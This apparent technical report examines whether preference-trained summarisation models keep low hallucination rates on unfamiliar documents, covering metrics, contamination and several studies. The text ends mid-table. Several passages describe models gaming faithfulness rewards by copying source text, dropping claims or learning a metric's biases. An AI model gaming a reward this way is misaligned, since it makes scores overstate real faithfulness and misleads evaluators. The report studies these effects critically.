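# Testing whether a summarisation model's low hallucination rate holds on unfamiliar documents

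## What is being measured, and against which training data

Language models write fluent summaries, but some contain hallucinations, which are statements that the source document does not support. One remedy is preference training, in which developers take pairs of summaries of the same document and adjust the model to favour the better one. They then count the hallucinations in its summaries of a set of test documents and report a rate, which is often low.

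The test documents usually come from the same dataset as the training documents. Two common datasets are XSum, which holds 226,711 BBC articles each paired with a one-sentence summary, and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. A hospital or law firm that wants to use the model has very different documents, so it needs to test whether the low rate holds on them. That test can be flawed from the start if it defines hallucination loosely or uses documents that are less new to the model than they look.

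### Faithfulness and hallucination

Take an invented news item:

> The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Monday after staff walked out over pay. The operator expects to reopen it on Thursday.

Here are three possible summaries.

- "A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower, probably until Thursday."
- "A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower, probably until Tuesday."
- "A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower, built for the 1889 World's Fair, probably until Thursday."

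The summary that gives only the dispute and the Thursday reopening is faithful because the document supports every statement in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a summary hallucinated when it contains a span of words that the document does not support. They do not count paraphrases or inferences as hallucinations, so the words "pay dispute" are acceptable: they appear nowhere in the document but follow from it.

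"Tuesday" contradicts the document, which Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call an intrinsic hallucination. The World's Fair is an extrinsic hallucination because the document neither supports nor contradicts it, and it counts as one even though it is true. Faithfulness is whether a summary agrees with the document, while factuality is whether it agrees with the world, so a summary can have either without the other. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, give the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is then factually correct but unfaithful to the passage.

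Maynez and colleagues argue for a more lenient rule, under which additions from background knowledge are acceptable if they are true and make the summary better. This rule can mislead in a test on unfamiliar documents. A model that adds a date to a story about the Eiffel Tower is drawing on parametric knowledge, meaning what it remembers from training, and the date is probably right because the building is famous. If the model adds details to a company's internal memo in the same way, they will mostly be made up. A lenient count would then show more hallucination on the memo even though the model had behaved the same way on both documents. Even on BBC news, the lenient rule would excuse few additions, because Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false.

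### One set of summaries, several rates

In this report, "hallucination rate" without a qualifier means the share of summaries that contain at least one hallucination, a claim with no support in the document. The rate per claim can be different. Suppose ten summaries contain five claims each, and six of the fifty claims are hallucinations. If four are in one summary and two other summaries have one each, the rate per summary is 30% (3 of 10) and the rate per claim is 12% (6 of 50). If the six were spread over six summaries, the rate per summary would double to 60%, but the rate per claim would still be 12%.

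The rate per summary also depends on the summary's length. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of lacking support, a five-claim summary contains a hallucination about 10% of the time and a fifteen-claim summary about 26% of the time. If the new documents are longer than the old ones and lead to longer summaries, the rate per summary will rise even if the rate per claim stays the same.

A hallucination rate also depends on which statements are counted. Bao and colleagues had human annotators label hallucinations as unwanted, questionable (people disagree about whether it is a hallucination) or benign (clearly a hallucination, but one that a reader would accept). For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate was 39.34% counting only unwanted hallucinations, 52.46% with questionable ones added, and 65.57% with benign ones as well. The ranking of models also changed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth of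 ten on unwanted hallucinations but tied for seventh when all three categories were counted. A percentage is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing which categories it includes. These figures don't estimate how often the models hallucinate on ordinary documents, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

### How developers make a summariser

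In pre-training, the first stage, the developer typically has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus taken largely from the web. The model acquires both its command of language and its parametric knowledge during this stage.

The developer then trains the model to reproduce reference summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The references are not always faithful to the articles. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check summaries of 500 XSum articles, and 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as a hallucination. The journalists wrote these summaries as introductions to their articles and often included true information that the rest of the article lacks. A model that imitates them well will also learn to add information that isn't in the article, but with less knowledge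 to draw on.

Preference training is the last stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of summaries, the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the summariser to produce output that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the summariser close to its SFT version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that this penalty stops the summariser from drifting away from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The training method therefore already allows for the possibility that the reward model may generalise poorly.

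Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the same paper introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is a document, $y_w$ the preferred summary of it and $y_l$ the rejected one.
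- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that set.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to summary $y$ given document $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of those two probabilities: above 1 if training has made the summary more likely, below 1 if less.
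- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss discourages movement away from the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The two models start out identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the input to $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence on each update. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, it can fall even when the preferred summary becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

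The loss is averaged only over $\mathcal{D}$, so it contains no term for any other document. Training still affects summaries of other documents, since the same weights produce every summary, but that change is a side effect and has to be measured. The formula also contains no term for faithfulness. The model learns whatever led the person or program comparing the summaries to choose $y_w$ over $y_l$.

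### New to which data?

A document is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, and a preference-trained summariser has been trained on several.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained models on preferences derived from automatic metrics, with no human comparisons. For each XSum article or TL;DR post, the model being trained generated two similar summaries. Two metrics then scored both: SBERTScore, which compares sentences by similarity of meaning, and SummaC, which estimates whether the document entails the summary. A pair was used for training only if both metrics scored the same summary higher. This filter removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

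A document could be unfamiliar relative to the articles behind the preference pairs, the data from any earlier fine-tuning, the pre-training text, or the data behind the metrics, though people tend to forget the metrics. Maynez and colleagues trained an entailment classifier on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and warned that it was "not optimal" for matching whole BBC articles with summaries. Ye and colleagues left out metrics based on question answering, partly because those need a question generator trained on the dataset being evaluated, and none was available for TL;DR. If a metric is unreliable on some kind of document, it will label pairs from those documents badly, and the summariser will learn from the bad labels. A reward model can be unreliable in the same way, and so can the judge that later counts the hallucinations.

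Suppose a developer pre-trained a model on web text up to the end of 2024, then ran SFT and preference training on Reddit posts, with labels from a metric trained on news summaries. Four test documents would relate to the model's training data roughly as follows.

| Test document | Relative to the preference pairs | Relative to pre-training | Relative to the metric's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
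| Held-out Reddit post from 2015 | New text, familiar kind | Probably seen | Unfamiliar kind |
| News article from 2015 | Unfamiliar kind | Probably seen | Familiar kind |
| News article from 2026 | Unfamiliar kind | New text, familiar kind | Familiar kind |
| Unpublished engineering report | Unfamiliar kind | New text, perhaps a rare kind | Unfamiliar kind |

If a write-up uses the term "out-of-distribution" for both news articles and the engineering report, readers can't tell how hard the test was.

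"Probably seen" is a reasonable guess for old public documents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) searched for test summaries in C4, a pre-training corpus filtered from an April 2019 web crawl. C4 has more than 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the search found exact matches for 15.49% of XSum's test summaries. For TIFU, another summarisation dataset, it found matches for 24.88% in the version with short summaries and 1.87% in the version with long ones. There is evidence that models have seen the articles too. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compared how well several models predicted XSum examples with how well they predicted BBC articles from June 2023, and found significant memorisation of XSum in every foundation model it examined.

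Similar text in the training data may matter more than exact copies of the test documents. In a case study on three summarisation datasets, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often scored higher after continued pre-training on altered versions of the test data, and suggested that the gain might come from seeing more text of the right kind. The scores measured general summary quality, not hallucination directly. If the suggestion is right, removing the test articles from the corpus would not make BBC news unfamiliar to a model trained on a great deal of other BBC news. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pre-training data.

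*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats true out-of-distribution data as hard to define for models with very large pre-training corpora. To get a clear case, its experiment used a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories and then introduced typos, which those stories should not have contained. People evaluating a commercial summariser don't have that control, and often cannot inspect the training data at all. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 619 experiments, uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim a difference between training and test data without checking it. It also sorts experiments by where the difference lies, for instance between fine-tuning data and test data or between pre-training data and test data. A usable claim that documents are unfamiliar specifies the training set and how the documents differ from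 it, such as "news articles, where the preference pairs came from Reddit".

### Four rates and two measures

With the training set named, the comparison needs four hallucination rates. Call the kind of document used in preference training the source domain and the new kind the target domain. Measure the model just before preference training on source documents ($S_0$) and target documents ($T_0$), then measure it again afterwards ($S_1$ and $T_1$). Two quantities follow:

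$$\text{generalisation gap} = T_1 - S_1 \qquad\qquad \text{retained reduction} = \frac{T_0 - T_1}{S_0 - S_1}$$

The generalisation gap is how much more often the finished model hallucinates on target documents than on source documents. The retained reduction is the share of the improvement on source documents that carried over to target documents. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as two invented models show.

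| | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $T_0$ | $T_1$ | Generalisation gap | Retained reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, tested on court rulings | 20% | 8% | 45% | 36% | 28 points | 75% |
| Model B, tested on short news items | 20% | 8% | 12% | 12% | 4 points | 0% |

Model A has a large gap. It hallucinates in more than a third of its summaries of court rulings, so anyone who expected 8% would be badly misled. Most of the benefit of preference training still transferred, since it removed 12 points on source documents and 9 on rulings. Model B has a small gap and a respectable 12% hallucination rate on news items, but preference training did not lower that rate. If the rate on news had risen to 15%, the retained reduction would have been −25%, meaning the training reduced hallucination on Reddit posts but increased it on news.

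Someone deciding whether to use Model A on court rulings should look at $T_1$ before either derived figure, because 36% is the hallucination rate they will get. The retained reduction is for someone deciding whether the preference training was worth doing. It compares reductions in percentage points, which is debatable. In relative terms, Model A's rate fell by 60% on source documents and only 20% on rulings, which makes the transfer look much weaker. The ratio is also unstable when $S_0 - S_1$ is small, and a target rate that starts at 3% cannot fall by 12 points however good the training is. Any report of the retained reduction therefore has to include all four rates.

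The rates before training help separate a failure to generalise from the difficulty of the new documents. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, using scores where higher is better. A model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 on domain B, a drop of 15 points. But a model trained on B would have scored only 80 on B, so 10 of the 15 points reflect a harder domain and 5 reflect the shift. Across more than 14,000 domain shifts, including summarisation of Reddit posts from five subject areas, they found that a harder target domain could often explain a large drop. They measured general task performance, not hallucination rates.

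Their method applies here but needs a fifth measurement. Suppose a version of Model A given preference training on court rulings had reached 33% on them. Then 3 points of the 28-point gap would come from training on the wrong kind of document and 25 from the rulings being harder to summarise faithfully. This measurement requires preference pairs from the target domain, which people in this situation usually don't have. Model A before preference training is an easier control to obtain, and its gap was already 25 points.

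Only the preference training may differ between "before" and "after", so the prompt, documents, judge and decoding strategy (the rule for picking words from the model's probabilities) must stay the same. Decoding alone can outweigh every other difference. Ye and colleagues tested the summarisation model BART on XSum with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, and it scored 61.9 when it searched for a highly probable summary but 19.2 when it sampled words at random. The training behind the "before" model also has to be described. Two of their four models, LLaMA-3.2 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning before release. For those two, a retained reduction would reflect only the latest round of training, on top of earlier rounds whose data the experimenters did not choose.

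## What preference training has been shown to do

Several studies report that preference training made summaries more faithful. Most tested the model on new documents from the training dataset, so they give results before and after training for the source domain but none for a target domain. Many also report an average score from an automatic metric, which can't be read as a hallucination rate.

### InstructGPT

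*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports early hallucination rates for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human feedback. Contractors wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ranked model outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rates are for closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, where the output should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

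The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues split the data by user ID, so no customer had prompts in both the training set and the test set. They also capped each customer at 200 prompts and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. Splitting by user is stricter than splitting at random. If a company pasted a new sales report into the same prompt every week, a random split would put nearly identical prompts in both sets. However, all the customers used the same web interface, and OpenAI left out data from their finished applications, so the test set contained familiar kinds of prompt from new customers.

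The 21% figure covers several tasks, including summarisation and closed-domain question answering, which made up 4.2% and 2.6% of the prompts used for the reward model. Comparing it with the GPT-3 baseline of 41% also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because that baseline had been through neither SFT nor preference training. Using 41% as $S_0$ would therefore attribute any effect of SFT to preference training.

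Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT could follow instructions that were very rare in its fine-tuning data, such as requests to summarise computer code. They checked informally whether the model did the task and did not count hallucinations.

### Labelling pairs with two metrics

People weigh many qualities at once when they compare summaries, and Ye and colleagues argue that factual errors get too little weight in their choices, so they replaced human judges with two metrics. Their summary pairs are also unusually similar because of the decoding strategy. Beam search keeps several likely partial summaries at each step and ends with a ranked list of complete ones. Ye and colleagues paired the top summary with either the second-ranked one or the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token every time.

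The two summaries in such a pair often differ by only a few words. For BART on XSum, their average similarity was 0.94 when the second summary was the runner-up, 0.83 when it was the greedy output, and 0.35 when it was randomly sampled. Similar pairs make the model less likely to learn differences unrelated to faithfulness. If the faithful summary is short and plain and the unfaithful one is long and chatty, the model may learn to be short and plain. This is less likely if they differ only in a date, because the pair contains little else to learn from.

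Ye and colleagues then used DPO to train the model on the pairs that SBERTScore and SummaC labelled the same way. They measured the effect with AlignScore, which splits the document and the summary into chunks, finds the document chunk that best supports each summary chunk, and averages the resulting scores. A higher average means the document supports the summary better.

| Model and test documents | AlignScore before | After training on metric labels | After training on human preferences |
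|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 61.9 | 86.6 | – |
| GPT-J, XSum | 59.7 | 75.8 | – |
| LLaMA, XSum | 86.1 | 88.7 | – |
| DeepSeek, XSum | 82.5 | 83.2 | – |
| BART, TL;DR | 84.9 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-J, TL;DR | 89.6 | 93.8 | 81.5 |
| LLaMA, TL;DR | 91.4 | 93.5 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek, TL;DR | 89.1 | 90.9 | – |

The gains varied widely between models. BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, gained 24.7 points on XSum, while LLaMA and DeepSeek started above 80 and gained 2.6 and 0.7. Ye and colleagues trained each model with both kinds of pair and reported the better result. The choice of pair made little difference for BART on XSum (86.6 against 86.1) but more for GPT-J (75.8 against 70.9).

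AlignScore is an average of how well summaries match their articles, so a score of 86.6 does not mean that 13.4% of summaries contain a hallucination. The average could rise because a few terrible summaries became passable or because every summary improved slightly, and these changes would affect the hallucination rate quite differently. Ye and colleagues also used ChatGPT to sort errors by type. After training, it labelled more summaries as fully correct and found mostly fewer errors involving names, relationships and quantities.

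By contrast, ordinary human-preference training lowered AlignScore on TL;DR, by 11.8 points for BART and 8.1 for GPT-J. So preference training can apparently make a model less faithful even on the kind of document it trained on. The evidence is firmer for BART, because scores from FactCC, an older classifier that estimates whether the document entails the summary, also fell for BART (43.2 to 41.5) but rose for GPT-J (30.9 to 34.1).

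Ye and colleagues used different metrics for training and evaluation, which helps prevent models from scoring well simply by learning to satisfy the evaluation metric. The separation is only partial, because SummaC, AlignScore and FactCC all rely on models that judge whether one text supports another, and these models may make the same errors. The summarisation models were also trained and tested on documents from the same two datasets, XSum and TL;DR, so the test documents were of the same kinds as the training documents.

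The summaries also seem to have lost detail. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of summaries for overall quality, using 500 documents from each dataset. It preferred the newly trained models' summaries in 39% to 51% of comparisons with the models before training, and in 39% to 43% of comparisons with the models trained on human preferences. The reason it usually gave was that the preferred summary had more detail. Ye and colleagues infer that their models drop details to avoid mistakes. That is plausible, but it rests on one language model's explanations of its own choices, and they did not count the claims in each summary.

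### Other ways to make the pairs

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, always labelled the beam-search summary as preferred and a randomly sampled one as rejected, without using people or metrics to judge them. For GPT-J they raised the sampling temperature to 5, which makes unlikely words far more likely to appear. On TL;DR the preferred summaries averaged 89.19 on AlignScore and the rejected ones 24.66, so the model was learning to avoid very bad text.

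SFT used the training portion of each dataset, preference training used the validation portion, and the final test used the test portion. The three stages therefore used different documents, but of the same kind. After this preference training, GPT-J's AlignScore on TL;DR rose from 89.21 to 91.61. Versions trained on human preferences scored 83.10 with reinforcement learning and 88.12 with DPO. Gains for the other combinations of model and dataset ranged from 0.4 points (LLaMA 2 on TL;DR) to 4.6 (BART on XSum).

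Choi and colleagues also compared AlignScore with human judgements on 100 Reddit posts. They chose 50 where their model scored above 0.5 and the human-preference DPO model scored 0.5 or below, and 50 where the scores were the other way round. The human evaluators preferred the summary with the higher AlignScore in 69 of the 100 cases. That is more than the 50 expected by chance, but the sample included only pairs with clearly different scores, and the evaluators were choosing the better summary overall.

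When Choi and colleagues repeated the training for several rounds, using the newest model's summaries as the preferred ones, the model copied more and more from the post and its faithfulness score rose. In one example, the summary after the third round was almost the post's title. Copying does reduce hallucination, and it may suit a reader who wants extracts, but it does not show that the model has become better at putting a document into its own words.

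Ye and colleagues' results may understate how well this method works. In their experiments it lowered LLaMA's AlignScore on XSum from 86.1 to 79.8, but they used pairs of similar summaries, and Choi and colleagues had already found that the method fails on those. Pairing beam search with greedy decoding lowered Choi and colleagues' GPT-J model's score from 89.21 to 51.96. With dissimilar pairs, which suit the method better, BART scored 66.4 on XSum, compared with 72.0 when the labels were based on the two metrics.

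Another approach is to damage a good summary. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) had a language model replace names, dates and other entities in reference summaries with false ones, then paraphrase some of the sentences to add unsupported information. They used DPO to train small Qwen2.5 models to prefer the original to the damaged copy. GPT-4o acted as the judge, breaking each summary into separate statements and checking them against the source. Its prompt describes the source texts as taken from news articles, and the published examples are news stories.

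The share of supported statements rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, though a fuller table in the appendix puts the starting point at 0.74. The hallucination rate per claim therefore fell from 28% (or 26%) to 23%. The supported share rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for the 1.5-billion model, and from 0.95 to 0.96 for the 7-billion model, where SFT alone also reached 0.96. A change of 0.01 is very little for this judge. Even summaries that human annotators had found free of hallucinations averaged only 0.97, while those with hallucinations averaged 0.81.

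Larger models may gain less because they start with fewer hallucinations. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the share of unfaithful summaries in its training data for two Llama models on three datasets. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the shares were 64% on CNN/DailyMail news, 83% on SAMSum chat conversations and 70% on XSum. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were 17%, 30% and 25%. A single average over the three datasets would hide that the larger model was unfaithful nearly twice as often on chats as on CNN/DailyMail.

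*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest evaluation, because clinicians marked the hallucinations. The model turned the record of a hospital stay, taken from the MIMIC-IV-Note collection of real clinical notes, into a plain-language summary for the patient. A detector marked suspicious passages in each draft, the model rewrote them, and the process repeated up to a fixed limit. DPO then trained the model to prefer the revised summary to its first draft. Two clinicians checked each summary independently, without knowing which model had written it, and then settled their differences.

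In a study by Seethakantha and colleagues, clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries before preference training and 15 after it, a fall of 48%. After supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by clinicians, the count was 57. Real patient summaries draw on more than the hospital-stay record, so a model that imitates them learns to add facts it hasn't been given, as BART can from the BBC's introductions. The result for a smaller Llama was similar (26 to 13), but the count for Google's Gemma model fell only from 15 to 13, and a single clinician counted for both. The researchers give only totals and do not say how many summaries the clinicians read, so readers can't calculate a hallucination rate.

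For Llama-3.1-8B, training reduced unsupported statements from 21 to 7 but left the number of contradictions at 8. Only one contradiction remained when the rewriting was guided by MedCat, a tool that matches medical concepts in the summary with concepts in the record, and there was no further training. The detector is therefore probably not the reason contradictions persisted, even though a summary can contradict the record without mentioning any new concept. The counts are small, and it isn't clear why the training didn't reproduce that part of the improvement. A hospital whose notes tend to provoke contradictions might see a much smaller reduction than the overall 48%.

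Seethakantha and colleagues leave transfer to other kinds of medical note, and to documents outside medicine, as an open question.

### Testing on tasks left out of training

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, trained models on short question-answering exercises and tested them on summarisation, among other tasks. Their method, CANOE, starts with facts from the Wikidata database, such as that Super Mario comes from Japan. GPT-4o writes a passage containing the fact and a question about it. Some exercises need several steps of reasoning, some mix several passages, and some deliberately include a false fact. If the passage says that Super Mario comes from Brazil, the right answer is Brazil, and a model that answers Japan from knowledge stored in its weights is marked wrong.

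The training uses reinforcement learning with fixed rules, so it needs no preference pairs. Like preference training, it generates several answers and favours the better ones. The model writes a full answer and then a short one, and earns a reward if the short answer is correct. The full answer then replaces the passage, and the model earns a second reward if it can still find the correct short answer there. It earns a third reward for following the required format.

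Si and colleagues judged the longer tasks with MiniCheck, which checks whether the source supports each statement. They failed any response with at least one unsupported statement, so 100 minus their score is the hallucination rate in the usual sense. After CANOE training, the rate on XSum fell from 35.8% to 25.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 36.6% to 27.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, although that training included no summarisation tasks. The underlying models had probably already seen XSum's BBC articles, though, because the dataset has leaked widely into pre-training data.

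The same experiments include two methods that do use preference pairs. One, Context-DPO, trains on pairs of faithful and unfaithful short answers. It raised Llama's accuracy on ConFiQA, a set of questions about passages with false facts, from 58.2% to 72.9%, and Qwen's from 61.0% to 70.6%. These gains did not carry over to summarisation on XSum, where Llama's hallucination rate barely changed, from 35.8% to 34.8%, and Qwen's rose from 36.6% to 39.8%.

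SCOPE, which builds its own preference pairs for a chosen task, allows the comparison that most studies lack. Si and colleagues used it to train on XSum, then also tested on WikiLarge, a text simplification dataset, and CLAPNQ, which requires long answers to questions from a passage. The retained reduction can be calculated directly from these results, with XSum as the source domain.

| Model and test task | Hallucination rate before | After | Fall | Retained reduction |
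|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, XSum (source) | 35.8% | 29.7% | 6.1 points | – |
| Llama-3-8B, WikiLarge | 22.9% | 19.7% | 3.2 points | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B, CLAPNQ | 41.5% | 40.2% | 1.3 points | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSum (source) | 36.6% | 31.7% | 4.9 points | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WikiLarge | 42.2% | 28.0% | 14.2 points | 290% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CLAPNQ | 38.8% | 36.8% | 2.0 points | 41% |

For Llama, about half of the improvement carried over to simplification and a fifth to long answers. Qwen's 290% transfer is measured from a suspicious starting rate. Before any extra training, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen hallucinated in only 17.7% of its simplifications and the 32-billion version in 42.3%, so something other than faithfulness may be affecting the scores, perhaps how well each model followed the instructions. On ConFiQA, which asks questions about passages with false facts, SCOPE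 raised Llama's accuracy from 58.2% to 64.6% but lowered Qwen's from 61.0% to 47.9%.

These results have two limitations. Si and colleagues were promoting CANOE and ran the rival methods themselves, so SCOPE and Context-DPO may not have had the tuning their inventors would have given them. The task also changed along with the documents. Gains that fail to transfer from summarising news to answering questions might still transfer from news to court rulings, or from Reddit posts to news, where the task stays the same.

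### Why a gain may fail to carry over

**The model may learn the biases of the metric that labelled its pairs.** SBERTScore gives a summary sentence a high score if it resembles some sentence in the document. A copied sentence gets full marks, and changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" probably lowers the score very little. Training on one metric can make results worse even on familiar documents. When Ye and colleagues used SummaC alone with runner-up pairs, GPT-J's AlignScore on XSum fell from 59.7 to 54.1. When they used SBERTScore alone with the same kind of pair, LLaMA's fell from 86.1 to 85.0. Combining the metrics and filtering out disagreements produced gains in both cases, but a filter can't remove mistakes that both metrics make. Those shared mistakes would be more common on a kind of document where both metrics are unreliable.

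Blind counting by clinicians largely rules this explanation out for the hospital notes, because a model that had only learned to score well on MedCat would not also have halved the number of errors that clinicians found. CANOE used no faithfulness metric in training, so its improvement on XSum can't come from learning one. Ye and colleagues can show only that the gain was not confined to the two metrics they trained on. TrueBrief has a related weakness, because a language model rewrote parts of every rejected summary and the trained model could learn to avoid that model's way of writing. Lakara and colleagues warn about this and tried to keep the damaged summaries close to the originals in style. The faithfulness score also depended on the amount of damage. It was 0.77 when a little unsupported information was added to the false entities and 0.71 when a lot was added.

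**The model may learn the style of one dataset.** XSum summaries average 23 words and TL;DR summaries 31, and each is a single sentence. A model trained on XSum might tend to invent people's job titles, because BBC introductions often include them. Preference training could correct that habit and sharply reduce the hallucination rate, but the correction would not help on engineering reports, where the typical mistake might be attaching a measurement to the wrong component. A study that trains and tests on the same dataset, as the clinical one does, cannot rule this out, however good its judge is. InstructGPT's test on held-out customers rules out one version of the problem, in which the model learns the quirks of particular customers. SCOPE's results suggest that some of the gain is specific to the training task and some is more general, and that the split varies by model.

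Preference training may teach a model to make fewer claims, which lowers the share of summaries that contain an unsupported one. If each claim has a 4% chance of lacking support, going from five claims to three cuts that share from about 18% to 12%, although the remaining claims are no more reliable. The gain disappears on a long contract that needs a long summary. Copying text from the document can also lower the rate, but this stops working when a useful summary has to combine facts from distant pages.

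Ye and colleagues cannot rule this out, and their comparisons of overall quality point towards it. Choi and colleagues saw copying increase over repeated rounds. Lakara and colleagues checked for omission by having GPT-4o score how completely each summary covered the key points. The score rose slightly for the smallest model (2.57 to 2.66 out of 5), barely changed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (3.22 to 3.20) and rose clearly for the largest (3.30 to 3.80), so omission is an unlikely explanation. In the clinical study, clinicians' relevance ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.90.

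CANOE shows that a faithfulness score can be badly misleading when a model finds a shortcut. With the reward for short answers alone, the model began to copy fragments of the passage instead of writing summaries. The quality score GPT-4o gave it dropped to 23.5, against 79.7 for the full method, and Si and colleagues declined to report a faithfulness score for that version because the copying had made it meaningless. The full method raised Llama's quality score on XSum from 70.9 to 85.8, so copied fragments are unlikely to explain its lower hallucination rate there. An evaluator can check this more directly by correcting for length and copying.

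InstructGPT's largest version had 175 billion parameters, but none of the other models trained in these experiments had more than 14 billion. Their gains may be weak evidence of what preference training does for much larger commercial systems.

The table groups the results by how the test documents relate to the training documents. Figures are hallucination rates unless labelled otherwise.

| Test documents | Study | Training material | Judge | Before and after |
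|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from new customers on the same platform | Ouyang and colleagues | Prompts from customers and contractors | Human raters | 41% (GPT-3), 21% (InstructGPT) |
| New documents from the same dataset | Ye and colleagues | XSum or TL;DR | AlignScore | BART on XSum: score of 61.9, then 86.6 |
| New documents from the same dataset | Choi and colleagues | XSum or TL;DR | AlignScore | GPT-J on TL;DR: score of 89.2, then 91.6 |
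| News articles, with no result for another kind | Lakara and colleagues | Reference summaries and damaged copies | GPT-4o | Smallest model: 28% of claims, then 23% |
| Clinical notes from the same collection | Seethakantha and colleagues | MIMIC-IV-Note | Clinicians | Llama-3.1-8B: 29 hallucinations, then 15 |
| News articles, after training on short questions | Si and colleagues, CANOE | Synthetic passages and questions | MiniCheck | Llama-3-8B: 35.8%, then 25.6% |
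| News articles, after training on short questions | Si and colleagues, testing Context-DPO | Faithful and unfaithful short answers | MiniCheck | Llama-3-8B: 35.8%, then 34.8%; Qwen2.5-7B: 36.6%, then 39.8% |
| Text to simplify, after training on news summaries | Si and colleagues, testing SCOPE | XSum | MiniCheck | Llama-3-8B: 22.9%, then 19.7% |
| Passages with questions needing long answers, after training on news summaries | Si and colleagues, testing SCOPE | XSum | MiniCheck | Llama-3-8B: 41.5%, then 40.2% |

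## Finding overlap between training and test data

A test document that isn't in the training data can still share text or facts with it. News agencies sell one story to dozens of papers, and doctors paste paragraphs from old notes into new ones. Most of the gains described so far come from models trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, where such overlap is especially likely. An evaluator has to check for overlap before trusting a hallucination rate.

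### Listing the training data and removing exact copies

The evaluator should first list every training set they can inspect, from the pre-training text to the preference pairs and the data used to train any metric that labelled those pairs, and record whether each set contains documents, summaries or both. Dodge and colleagues treat these cases separately, because a model trained on the reference summary of a test article can learn to copy it instead of summarising. A model trained only on the article has no summary to copy, though it may have learned the facts. Preference pairs are probably the worst place to find a test document, since they teach the model which errors to avoid when summarising that document.

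The evaluator then deletes any test document that appears word for word in one of these sets, ignoring capitals, punctuation and formatting. Even careful teams miss some copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. The reinforcement learning set contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team was reporting ZebraLogic scores and had run a standard filter to remove such copies. It has since fixed the error.

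### Counting shared word sequences

Light editing defeats an exact search, so the next search is for near-duplicates. The usual method splits each text into overlapping sequences of *n* words, known as n-grams, and counts how many appear in both texts. Suppose the training data contains these two invented summaries:

- "Staff at the Eiffel Tower have walked out over pay."
- "Thieves at the Louvre have stolen a painting."

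A test article has the reference summary "Staff at the Louvre have walked out over pay." Its nine words make six four-word sequences.

| Sequence in the test summary | In the training summaries? |
|---|---|
| staff at the Louvre | No |
| at the Louvre have | Yes, in the theft summary |
| the Louvre have walked | No |
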